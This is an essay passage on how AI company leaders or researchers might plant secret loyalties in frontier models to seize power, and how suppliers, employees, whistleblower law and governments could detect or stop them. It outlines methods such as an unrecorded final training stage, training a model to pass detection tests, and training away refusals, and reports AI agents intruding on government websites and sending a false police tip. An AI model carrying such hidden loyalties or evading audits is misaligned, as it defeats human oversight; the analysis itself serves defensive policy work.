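These cases suggest that investors mainly want a business to keep running and growing. Microsoft helped Altman return to OpenAI, while Neumann lost his job as WeWork's chief executive only when the company was running out of money. If an executive's plot to seize power also made the company richer, investors would be much more likely to support the executive than to force them out.

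### When the supplier is the danger

A power grab could also come from a cloud provider with access to a frontier model. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to include models that OpenAI might build after reaching AGI, and left Microsoft with rights to the models' weights and the code for further training. If the 2026 amendment preserved those rights, Microsoft's engineers could perhaps retrain a copy of an OpenAI model to obey someone at Microsoft.

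Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. PPC Land reported that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before OpenAI declared AGI, the 2025 terms limited the size of its models, but the limit was well above the largest systems of the time.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its most senior AI staff have some of the same means of seizing power as the leaders of frontier AI companies. Microsoft also does a lot of business with governments. But Nadella has no special voting shares, so his board could dismiss him more easily than Meta's could dismiss Zuckerberg. It is unclear whether Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models covers those that OpenAI uses only internally. If it doesn't, OpenAI's leaders would have better AI than Microsoft's.

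Amazon and Google are in a different position with Anthropic. They run its models in their data centres, but this doesn't entitle them to copy or retrain the models. Encryption and access controls can make copying harder, though a provider's own security engineers could get around them more easily than most people could. Google has less need to copy Anthropic's models because it has its own frontier model.

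Musk can both build models and cut off competitors' computing power. He said in May that SpaceX might need Anthropic's capacity back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Under the June terms, that capacity was about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Giving them to xAI would strengthen it and weaken one of its main rivals. The ability to withdraw computing capacity could therefore help an executive seize power, as well as help someone stop him.

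### What a public listing changes

A private company that needs billions of dollars has to satisfy a few large investors, who can demand special rights. Once its shares trade publicly, it can raise money from thousands of investors who cannot negotiate terms. Anthropic gave up little control by going public, since Amazon's preferred stock had no votes before the listing either, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors.

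A stock market listing forces a company to tell outsiders more. It has to publish accounts every quarter and report many major events within four business days, and shareholders can sue if its statements mislead them. But executives who had secretly changed a model's loyalties would be very unlikely to disclose it, and companies can withhold even ordinary commercial terms, as Anthropic did when it blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

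SpaceX's filings show another gap. In May 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX whether it should publish its contracts with Anthropic. SpaceX answered that it wasn't substantially dependent on them, partly because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. The companies later more than doubled the monthly price and pushed back the earliest date on which either could give notice. SpaceX's later reports didn't name Anthropic, and the new terms became public when Anthropic filed for its own listing in October.

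### Contract terms that would make the check real

A supplier could stop an attempt much more reliably if its contract stated what evidence would justify suspending service. The evidence might show that executives had used the strongest model without monitoring, or that a dismissed chief executive was still directing the company's computers. An independent auditor should judge the evidence, because otherwise Musk could shut down a competitor by declaring its AI harmful. The supplier would then have to act within hours. Ending the suspension after a few days, unless a court extended it, would reduce the damage from a false alarm.

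Every large supplier would need the same clause, and the auditor would have to alert all of them at once so that the company couldn't move its work. Suppliers that compete with each other may break antitrust law if they agree to cut off a company, so the government might have to approve the arrangement. The suspension could begin with training and internal use, while hospitals and the company's other customers kept their service. A plotter might try to disguise his own work as a customer's, so the auditor would need records of both internal and customer use.

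Contracts could also strengthen the board. Suppliers could promise that if the board dismissed the company's leader, they would take instructions only from the person the directors named. Investors could make each instalment of funding depend on an audit confirming that nobody can use or retrain the strongest model without leaving a record. Investors already negotiate conditions about revenue and chip deliveries, so adding this one would not require a new kind of contract.

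A company that owns its data centres and has plenty of cash could refuse such terms. Lenders or chip suppliers might get it to accept some of them, but only while it needed their loans or chips. Outsiders would have a dependable way to stop Google, Meta or xAI only if a government required one by law.

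## Whether employees can refuse, resign or report

Even a company with its own data centres and plenty of cash needs people to prepare the training data, start the training run, read the security alerts and keep the machines working. Any of them can refuse an order or report it, and the more people a plan requires, the more likely it is that one of them will.

### How many helpers a plan needs

A plan's minimum number of helpers is the smallest number of people, besides the leader, whose work or permission it requires. Suppose planting a secret loyalty takes 1,000 days of skilled work and an executive wants to finish within 50 days. He needs 20 helpers if people do all of the work, but only two if AI does 90 percent of it.

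If each of n helpers independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting the leader, the chance that none does is 0.95^n.

| Share of the work AI does | Helpers needed | Chance that nobody refuses or reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 36% |
| 50% | 10 | 60% |
| 75% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 2 | 90% |

The executive's chances improve from about one in three to nine in ten, even though nobody has become more willing to help him. In practice, he would choose people he trusted, or divide the job into pieces that each looked harmless, so each helper's chance of refusing might be well below 5 percent. But one person's objection can encourage others to object, and colleagues who have no part in the plan may notice it.

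AI reduces an executive's need for employees' labour much more than his need for their permission. If two engineers have to approve every change to the training data, he must persuade, deceive or replace both of them, however good his AI is. He may be able to replace them. In one of Forethought's stories, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces dozens of human teams with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left to refuse when he later orders that a secret loyalty be built into AI systems.

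AI systems could refuse some requests themselves. Forethought recommends training them not to help anyone plant secret loyalties in AI systems or get around a company's security. It also recommends checking records of internal use for such attempts. An executive could have the refusals trained away, but might need other people's help to do it.

### What OpenAI's staff won in 2024

The staff letter that brought Altman back in 2023 showed how much power OpenAI's employees had when nearly all of them agreed. The disputes in 2024 involved far fewer employees.

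In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI removed it and released most former employees from their promises.

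Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned that same month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By August, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left, according to Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks.

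In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

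The dispute over exit agreements made it much easier for former OpenAI employees to speak. The letter took longer to have an effect. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the state's protections as a response to concerns from employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, senior researchers still at Anthropic, publicly supported parts of his account.

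Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful its AI was. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what competition might lead it to do later.

More than 100 million people or accounts viewed his post within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the difference was largely due to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by September. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Amodei soon presented a plan for more cautious development, according to a Ukrainian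 news report by Сизов (2026), *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*.

If attention depends this much on timing, someone who resigned to expose a plot couldn't count on getting it. Documents would probably help more than a general warning, but taking them could be illegal.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic in October that the company's culture was broken. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of precautions that nuclear power stations and airlines take, instead of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits,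 says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)).

OpenAI published stricter rules for internal models the following month. It had begun tightening them in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, so Robinson's essay may have made little difference.

Both men criticised haste and weak safeguards, which their colleagues could see every day. Far fewer people would be able to see a secret loyalty, so these cases are better evidence that staff will speak out than that they would know about a plot. High turnover makes a secret loyalty even harder to notice. Robinson said he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

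### Letters about military use and the pace of AI

Employees have sometimes stopped their company from doing military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work. An executive plotting to seize power would find it harder to hire another company, because every outsider he approached could report him.

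In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse too. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though after public criticism it added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned in March over how the company had handled the deal, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. The protests may have improved the terms of the deal without stopping it.

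In a larger letter in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training partly in response. But because Amodei signed the letter himself, it provides little evidence about whether employees would defy a chief executive.

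### What whistleblower laws cover

An employee who reports a plot risks losing their job, their shares and perhaps their career. Two laws and one bill would reduce that risk for some people.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | In force since January 2026 |
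| EU AI Act, through the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and serious dangers that a company fails to address | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the only publicly known companies above the training threshold were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also exceeded the revenue threshold,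 according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Training runs have grown since, so more companies have probably crossed the training threshold.

The larger companies must let covered employees report anonymously. They must also send the person who made the report monthly updates and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains. If the report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to send that person the summary. Evidence against a chief executive could therefore reach the board without going through him. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure reporting channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

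SB 53 is poorly suited to reports of a secret loyalty, however. An engineer who noticed strange training data might not count as a covered employee if their job did not involve safety. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the harm must arise in particular ways. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that obeyed the chief executive might not fit any of these descriptions.

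California also protects employees who report ordinary crimes, and this would cover reporting evidence of a planned coup. But building a hidden loyalty into a model may not be a crime, and an employee is likely to find the altered model long before finding any plan to use it.

The EU's protections cover more kinds of worker, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But these protections may not help a researcher in San Francisco, because European law can't easily stop an American company from firing someone there. The reported conduct must also breach the AI Act, which largely exempts research on models before they reach the market.

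The US bill is best suited to this danger. It would protect people who reported a substantial and specific danger to national security, even if the company had broken no law. A worker could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could remove those rights. Senators from both parties introduced the bill, but Congress has not yet enacted it.

None of these measures gives employees a general right to publish company secrets. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were ordinary discipline or retaliation without knowing what the researchers did, and colleagues with something to report may be just as unsure.

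### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that each company must win because only it would use the technology well. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit these researchers.

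Resigning deprives a company of skilled labour and can warn the public, as Coxon's resignation did. It may also be the only honest choice for someone whose presence makes a company look safer than it is. Marks wrote that employees become more concerned as they become more senior, and that companies keep building AI anyway. So concern among employees has not been enough to slow companies down.

Bengio acknowledges that people who stay at a company have far more information and resources than the public. When the danger is a plot to seize power, this is a strong reason to stay. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would report a plot, and an executive needs five helpers but can't tell who would report him. He has about a 59 percent chance of choosing five who wouldn't. If half of the 100 leave, his chance rises to about 76 percent.

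OpenAI's history partly supports this worry. After Leike left, the company dissolved the team he had led. In February 2026, it disbanded what seems to have been a successor team, according to Gizmodo. It later put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, decided to leave (The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The company might have made these changes even if everyone had stayed.

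People who leave can still act as a check. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an outside evaluator. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) warns that a company could go through an intelligence explosion without the public knowing. But METR depends on companies for access, and an employee may see an order that a visiting auditor would not.

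Whether resigning is the best choice depends on the employee's job. Someone who improves a product could leave without making a plot much easier, but someone who approves changes to training data or controls access to the weights is harder to replace as a potential witness to one. Employees might also achieve more by jointly promising to resign if the company crosses a stated line, such as giving the chief executive unmonitored use of its best model, than by leaving one at a time. They would have to make that threat while the company still needed them.

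### Signs that staff are losing leverage

A company could test how well it works without its employees by recording how much research its AI completes during holidays, when few people are there to help. If output hardly fell, the chief executive would have little to fear from a strike or mass resignation.

How often employees use reporting channels is harder to interpret. A fall in reports could mean that there were fewer problems, that employees were afraid to report them, or that fewer employees could see anything worth reporting. It would help to know how many people can still read the full training data and the records of internal use, and how often their objections change a decision.

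The clearest evidence of employees' power to stop a chief executive would be a list of the people who must approve a frontier training run, a change to its data or an exemption from monitoring. An oversight board like the one Stix and colleagues proposed would give staff leverage only if its members could refuse approval without losing their jobs. The list should also show which approvals come from AI, because a company could keep a rule requiring two reviewers while replacing both with models the chief executive controls. If 12 people had to approve a training run in 2026 and only two in 2028, both reporting to the chief executive, employees would have lost much of their power to stop him, even if the company still employed thousands.

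## Whether governments can see and stop a company

If AI took over most employees' work, the government might be the only body left that could stop a chief executive. Officials would have to see what he was doing, decide it was dangerous, and act before his company became too strong. In 2026 the US government got a company to switch off its best models within a day. But officials often learned about problems late or from outsiders, and had few settled rules for deciding what to do.

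### What companies have to disclose

Most disclosure rules cover models that companies sell. An executive's strongest model might never go on sale, so officials would need to know about internal models too.

| Rules | What officials learn about internal models | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
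| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as under SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a very large model exists or is on the way, but little else until it goes on sale in Europe | Days to about two weeks, depending on the harm |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Only what companies volunteer, which can include up to 30 days with a model before outside partners get it | Unknown, because the text is secret |

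SB 53 is the most useful of these because it is in force and directly covers internal use. The larger companies must also publish a framework that explains how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But each company assesses itself and sends only a summary to a state office that mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and fires. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits both these summaries and whistleblowers' reports. During an intelligence explosion, a summary sent every three months would soon be out of date.

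The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But the AI Act's exemption for research limits these powers too, and European officials can't search a data centre in Texas.

The US framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a classified process determines which models the order covers. The drafters cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and the order forbids officials to turn the review into a mandatory licence.

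A government review shortly before release gives insiders time to misuse a model before the government tests it. If the government had tested GPT-6 Astra for the 30 days before its release, OpenAI's researchers would still have had models of that class for about two weeks before the testing began. The government might never see a model that the company didn't intend to share.

The administration completed the framework at the beginning of August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices a month later for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown. The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since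 a company could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the names of the officials who decide or the law that lets them decide.

### How officials found out about problems in 2026

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June reportedly began when Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission mid-year. Görgen writes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed them.

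Australia's government found out later than it needed to that an OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health system. The break-in happened in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

These agents left traces on other people's computers, so outsiders had a chance of finding them, but a secret loyalty in an internal model would leave no such traces. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI concluded from the year's incidents that voluntary reports were not enough. He called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate, more visibility into internal deployment, and a government response that is ready before the next major incident. Of these, visibility into internal deployment would help most against a plot, because the plot's leader would try hard to avoid any reportable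 incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Görgen, one of its jobs would be to define how companies report incidents. Engineers at these companies know better than most officials what a useful report contains, but this arrangement would give executives a large say in what governments learn about their companies.

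### Deciding that a company is dangerous

Officials who received good information would still have to understand it. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) expected governments to keep lagging behind AI companies because policymaking is slow and public salaries are too low to attract scarce experts. Three years later Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the Trump administration had hired no experts and done no preparation because it had dismissed the risks. He also said it approved models through an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Khan worked for a Democratic administration, but the framework is secret, so his charge of opacity is hard to dispute.

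The law is also unclear. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't require approval of new models without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without one. Congress has passed no such law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had made the proposals of the House's AI task force obsolete (Duball). *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which could give federal officials much the same information as California gets, with the same gaps.

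A government may also gain a financial reason not to scrutinize a company too closely. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That stake would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. The money might benefit ordinary Americans, but officials who restrained OpenAI would reduce the value of a public fund.

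### Three interventions

When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on the military use of Claude, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry. On 27 February Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran at the time. He thinks the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies.

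OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day later. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, and the legal fight continued into the summer. So the government took business away from Anthropic and helped a competitor, but it didn't get Anthropic to give up its limits.

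The second intervention worked much faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

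Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began regaining access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

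OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the White House asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names the government knew. OpenAI agreed, but said this process should not become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because it almost certainly knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

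The June episodes show that the US government can take a model off the market very quickly, at least when the company obeys. Stopping a plot would be different, because the export controls kept foreigners and customers from using Anthropic's models but not its American staff. An executive who wanted exclusive access could have complied with the whole order and kept the model for himself. If he had ignored the order, the government would have needed police at the data centres to enforce it.

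### The commitment of 29 September

Three months later the same administration asked companies to police themselves. The "morally binding" agreement that they signed with Trump at the White House on 29 September has four parts, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
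- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so the commitment as written covers more of a company's work than the June framework does. An auditor with good access might find a secret loyalty. But the auditor would report to the board committee, and no public authority would receive the findings or be able to punish the company for them. At Meta and xAI, Zuckerberg and Musk can choose the directors who would sit on that committee.

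Trump compared the agreement to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that broke the agreement but didn't specify them.

Within weeks the White House took a harder line. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. The administration then declared that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the damage. VandeHei and Allen were struck by how soon this followed the president's endorsement of voluntary oversight. Companies would find it hard to predict from this record what the government will demand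 next. So would an executive planning to seize power, but he might expect to be safe as long as he stayed on good terms with the president.

### How the Chinese state controls company leaders

Chinese executives have much less room to defy their government. Segal writes that China's technology companies and the state don't always share the same interests, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. It sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies towards the government's goals, including military ones.

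The Chinese Communist Party has several ways to monitor and control companies. Its rules require a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, which gives it people inside nearly every large firm. State investors also take small stakes with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch.

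Officials can also act against individuals, as they did with Jack Ma. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Financial Times reported that when Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, the authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April 2026 the government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

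All this makes it very unlikely that the head of DeepSeek or Alibaba could openly challenge the state. It is less clear whether officials could find a secret loyalty in a model, since a Party committee can read a model's weights no better than an American auditor can. But trying to plant one would be much riskier personally for a Chinese executive than for an American one. The drawback is that no court, legislature or independent company could easily refuse if China's leader wanted AI that was loyal to him.

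### When the power to stop becomes the power to control

Democracies face a version of the same problem. A government strong enough to stop a company during an intelligence explosion could also take the company's AI for itself, and the person directing that government might be the one who wants to seize power.

Groups that usually disagree about regulation share this worry. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that must approve each model can demand concessions, because the company can't earn revenue from the model without approval. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones might restrict speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress says that under secret rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. The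 administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

The Pentagon dispute makes these fears more plausible. Anthropic's limits were meant to prevent its AI from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control, and a president planning a coup would want AI for both. The government used national security powers against Anthropic because it would not remove those limits. The June export controls may have been justified, as the Center for American Progress acknowledges, but outsiders can't check because the government never published its evidence.

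Separating the power to stop a model from the power to decide who uses it would help. A president who can only halt a model for two weeks gains some leverage over the company but can't use the model against his opponents. If he can also choose the first customers, as the White House partly did with GPT-5.6, he can give his allies the model first. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has also supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

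Court review need not cause delay if officials can stop the model first and defend the decision to a judge within days. If the alarm was false, the company would lose some revenue and perhaps part of its lead. But these proposals do little if the president is allied with the company and never orders the stop. In that case, someone else, such as a court acting on evidence from a state attorney general, would need the authority to send in inspectors.

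### Whether the state should run a single project

Some people would go further and merge frontier AI development into one government-controlled project. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues described a scenario in which fear of a catastrophe leads the United States to nationalise computing power, data centres, algorithms and talent, on the model of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

A single project would have advantages. Company leaders would lose their independent control of the strongest models. Inspectors would have one organisation to watch instead of five, and the army could guard it better against theft. Its managers could pause when they found a problem, because they would have no domestic rival. Voters could also remove the politicians in charge, whereas they have no power to remove a company leader such as Mark Zuckerberg.

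But the project would give the head of government exclusive access to the best AI in the country. No competing company could test its models or warn anyone about them. Pavel and colleagues also expected other governments to start their own projects for fear of falling behind, so a project meant to end the race between companies might start an arms race between countries. The project's managers would probably come from the companies, since few other people know how to do the work. An ambitious executive who had to give up his shares might still gain a security clearance and direct access to the president.

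The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Only a few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Despite the secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Nonplus attributes about 8 percentage points of risk to routes through company leaders and at least 11.5 to routes through heads of government, which gives a rough idea of the trade-off in nationalisation. Assuming the two don't overlap, making heads of government about 70 percent more likely to seize power would cancel the benefit of nationalisation, even if it completely eliminated the danger from company leaders. Giving one president the only frontier AI project could easily cause that large an increase, unless Congress and the courts had their own inspectors inside it. Several companies under strong inspection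 look safer, as long as none gets far ahead of the others.

### What would show that a government could act in time

The 19 days between the June order and the return of Anthropic's models were short by government standards. But if research ran ten times as fast, 19 days would bring more than six months of progress at today's pace. Even OpenAI, working on its own machines, took about two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving agent in September.

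A realistic drill would be the best evidence that a government could do better. Researchers could plant a harmless secret loyalty in one of a company's internal models without telling the inspectors which one. They could then time how long the inspectors took to find it, how long officials took to decide how to respond, and how long it took to stop every copy of the model. The government would need its own experts, enough computing power to test the model, an up-to-date list of the data centres and cloud accounts where the company could run it, and a way to cut off those machines without the chief executive's help.

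Even before a drill, legislators could learn a lot by asking who may order a shutdown, under which law, and who takes over if that official is unavailable or involved in the plot. If inspectors pass the drill at a company that opposes the president, they should repeat it at one that supplies the army and whose executives funded his campaign.

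## Chief executives compared with small groups of researchers

Inspectors who found a secretly loyal model would still have to work out who had made it loyal. The chief executive would be an obvious suspect, but a few researchers could have done it without telling the chief executive. Boards and voting rules would do little to stop those researchers, because directors rarely know what an individual researcher is working on.

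### Authority against access

A chief executive can get unusual access by asking for it. In Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project, the chief executive spends a month collecting administrative permissions, then tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating spies. They give him the rest of the access he needs without learning what it is for. A researcher who tried the same cover story would have to explain why the order hadn't come from the head of security. The chief executive can also transfer anyone who objects, which may not seem odd in a company that reorganises often.

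A chief executive usually lacks researchers' skill to change a model himself. Davidson told AXRP that the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty are those who run the last rounds of training, which give a model its personality and goals. They could add an extra stage at the end and leave it out of the records. It would help them to have accomplices on the team that tests models for hidden aims, but if these researchers could read the testers' code, they could train the model to pass the tests without accomplices.

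Researchers would have to hide all this from their employer, though their ordinary work makes that somewhat easier. Technical staff often retrain models as part of their research, and Forethought points out that any such run could produce a model that breaks the company's specification. But an altered copy on a researcher's own account is of little use for a coup. The researchers would have to get the change into the version the company uses or sells, where more people are likely to look at it.

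Researchers who made a model loyal to themselves would depend on the company to deploy it somewhere important. A chief executive could offer the model to the army at a low price, while researchers could only hope that somebody did. If the company fired them for an unrelated reason, they could no longer prevent the next round of training from removing the loyalty, and would have to rely on the model to preserve it.

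Researchers would also find it harder than chief executives would to take power openly. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that everyone else expects it to succeed. Davidson finds this fairly convincing. A famous executive with friends in government might persuade people that he had won, but few would believe an unknown engineer who made the same claim.

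Singh also found that coup attempts by the most senior officers succeed much more often than attempts by junior ones. But junior officers sometimes succeed, as when the 27-year-old Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the king of Libya in 1969. They commanded soldiers directly, much as researchers work directly on models.

### Whom writers on the subject worry about more

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think executives are more likely than senior employees to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, because executives have a lot of power over their companies and could have AI do the work.

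*AI Integrity* rates foreign states as the most likely to try to tamper with a frontier model. It rates company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but terrorist groups as less likely than states to succeed. Among insiders, it says executives need particular scrutiny because they can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. It doesn't say whether executives are more likely than researchers to tamper with a model.

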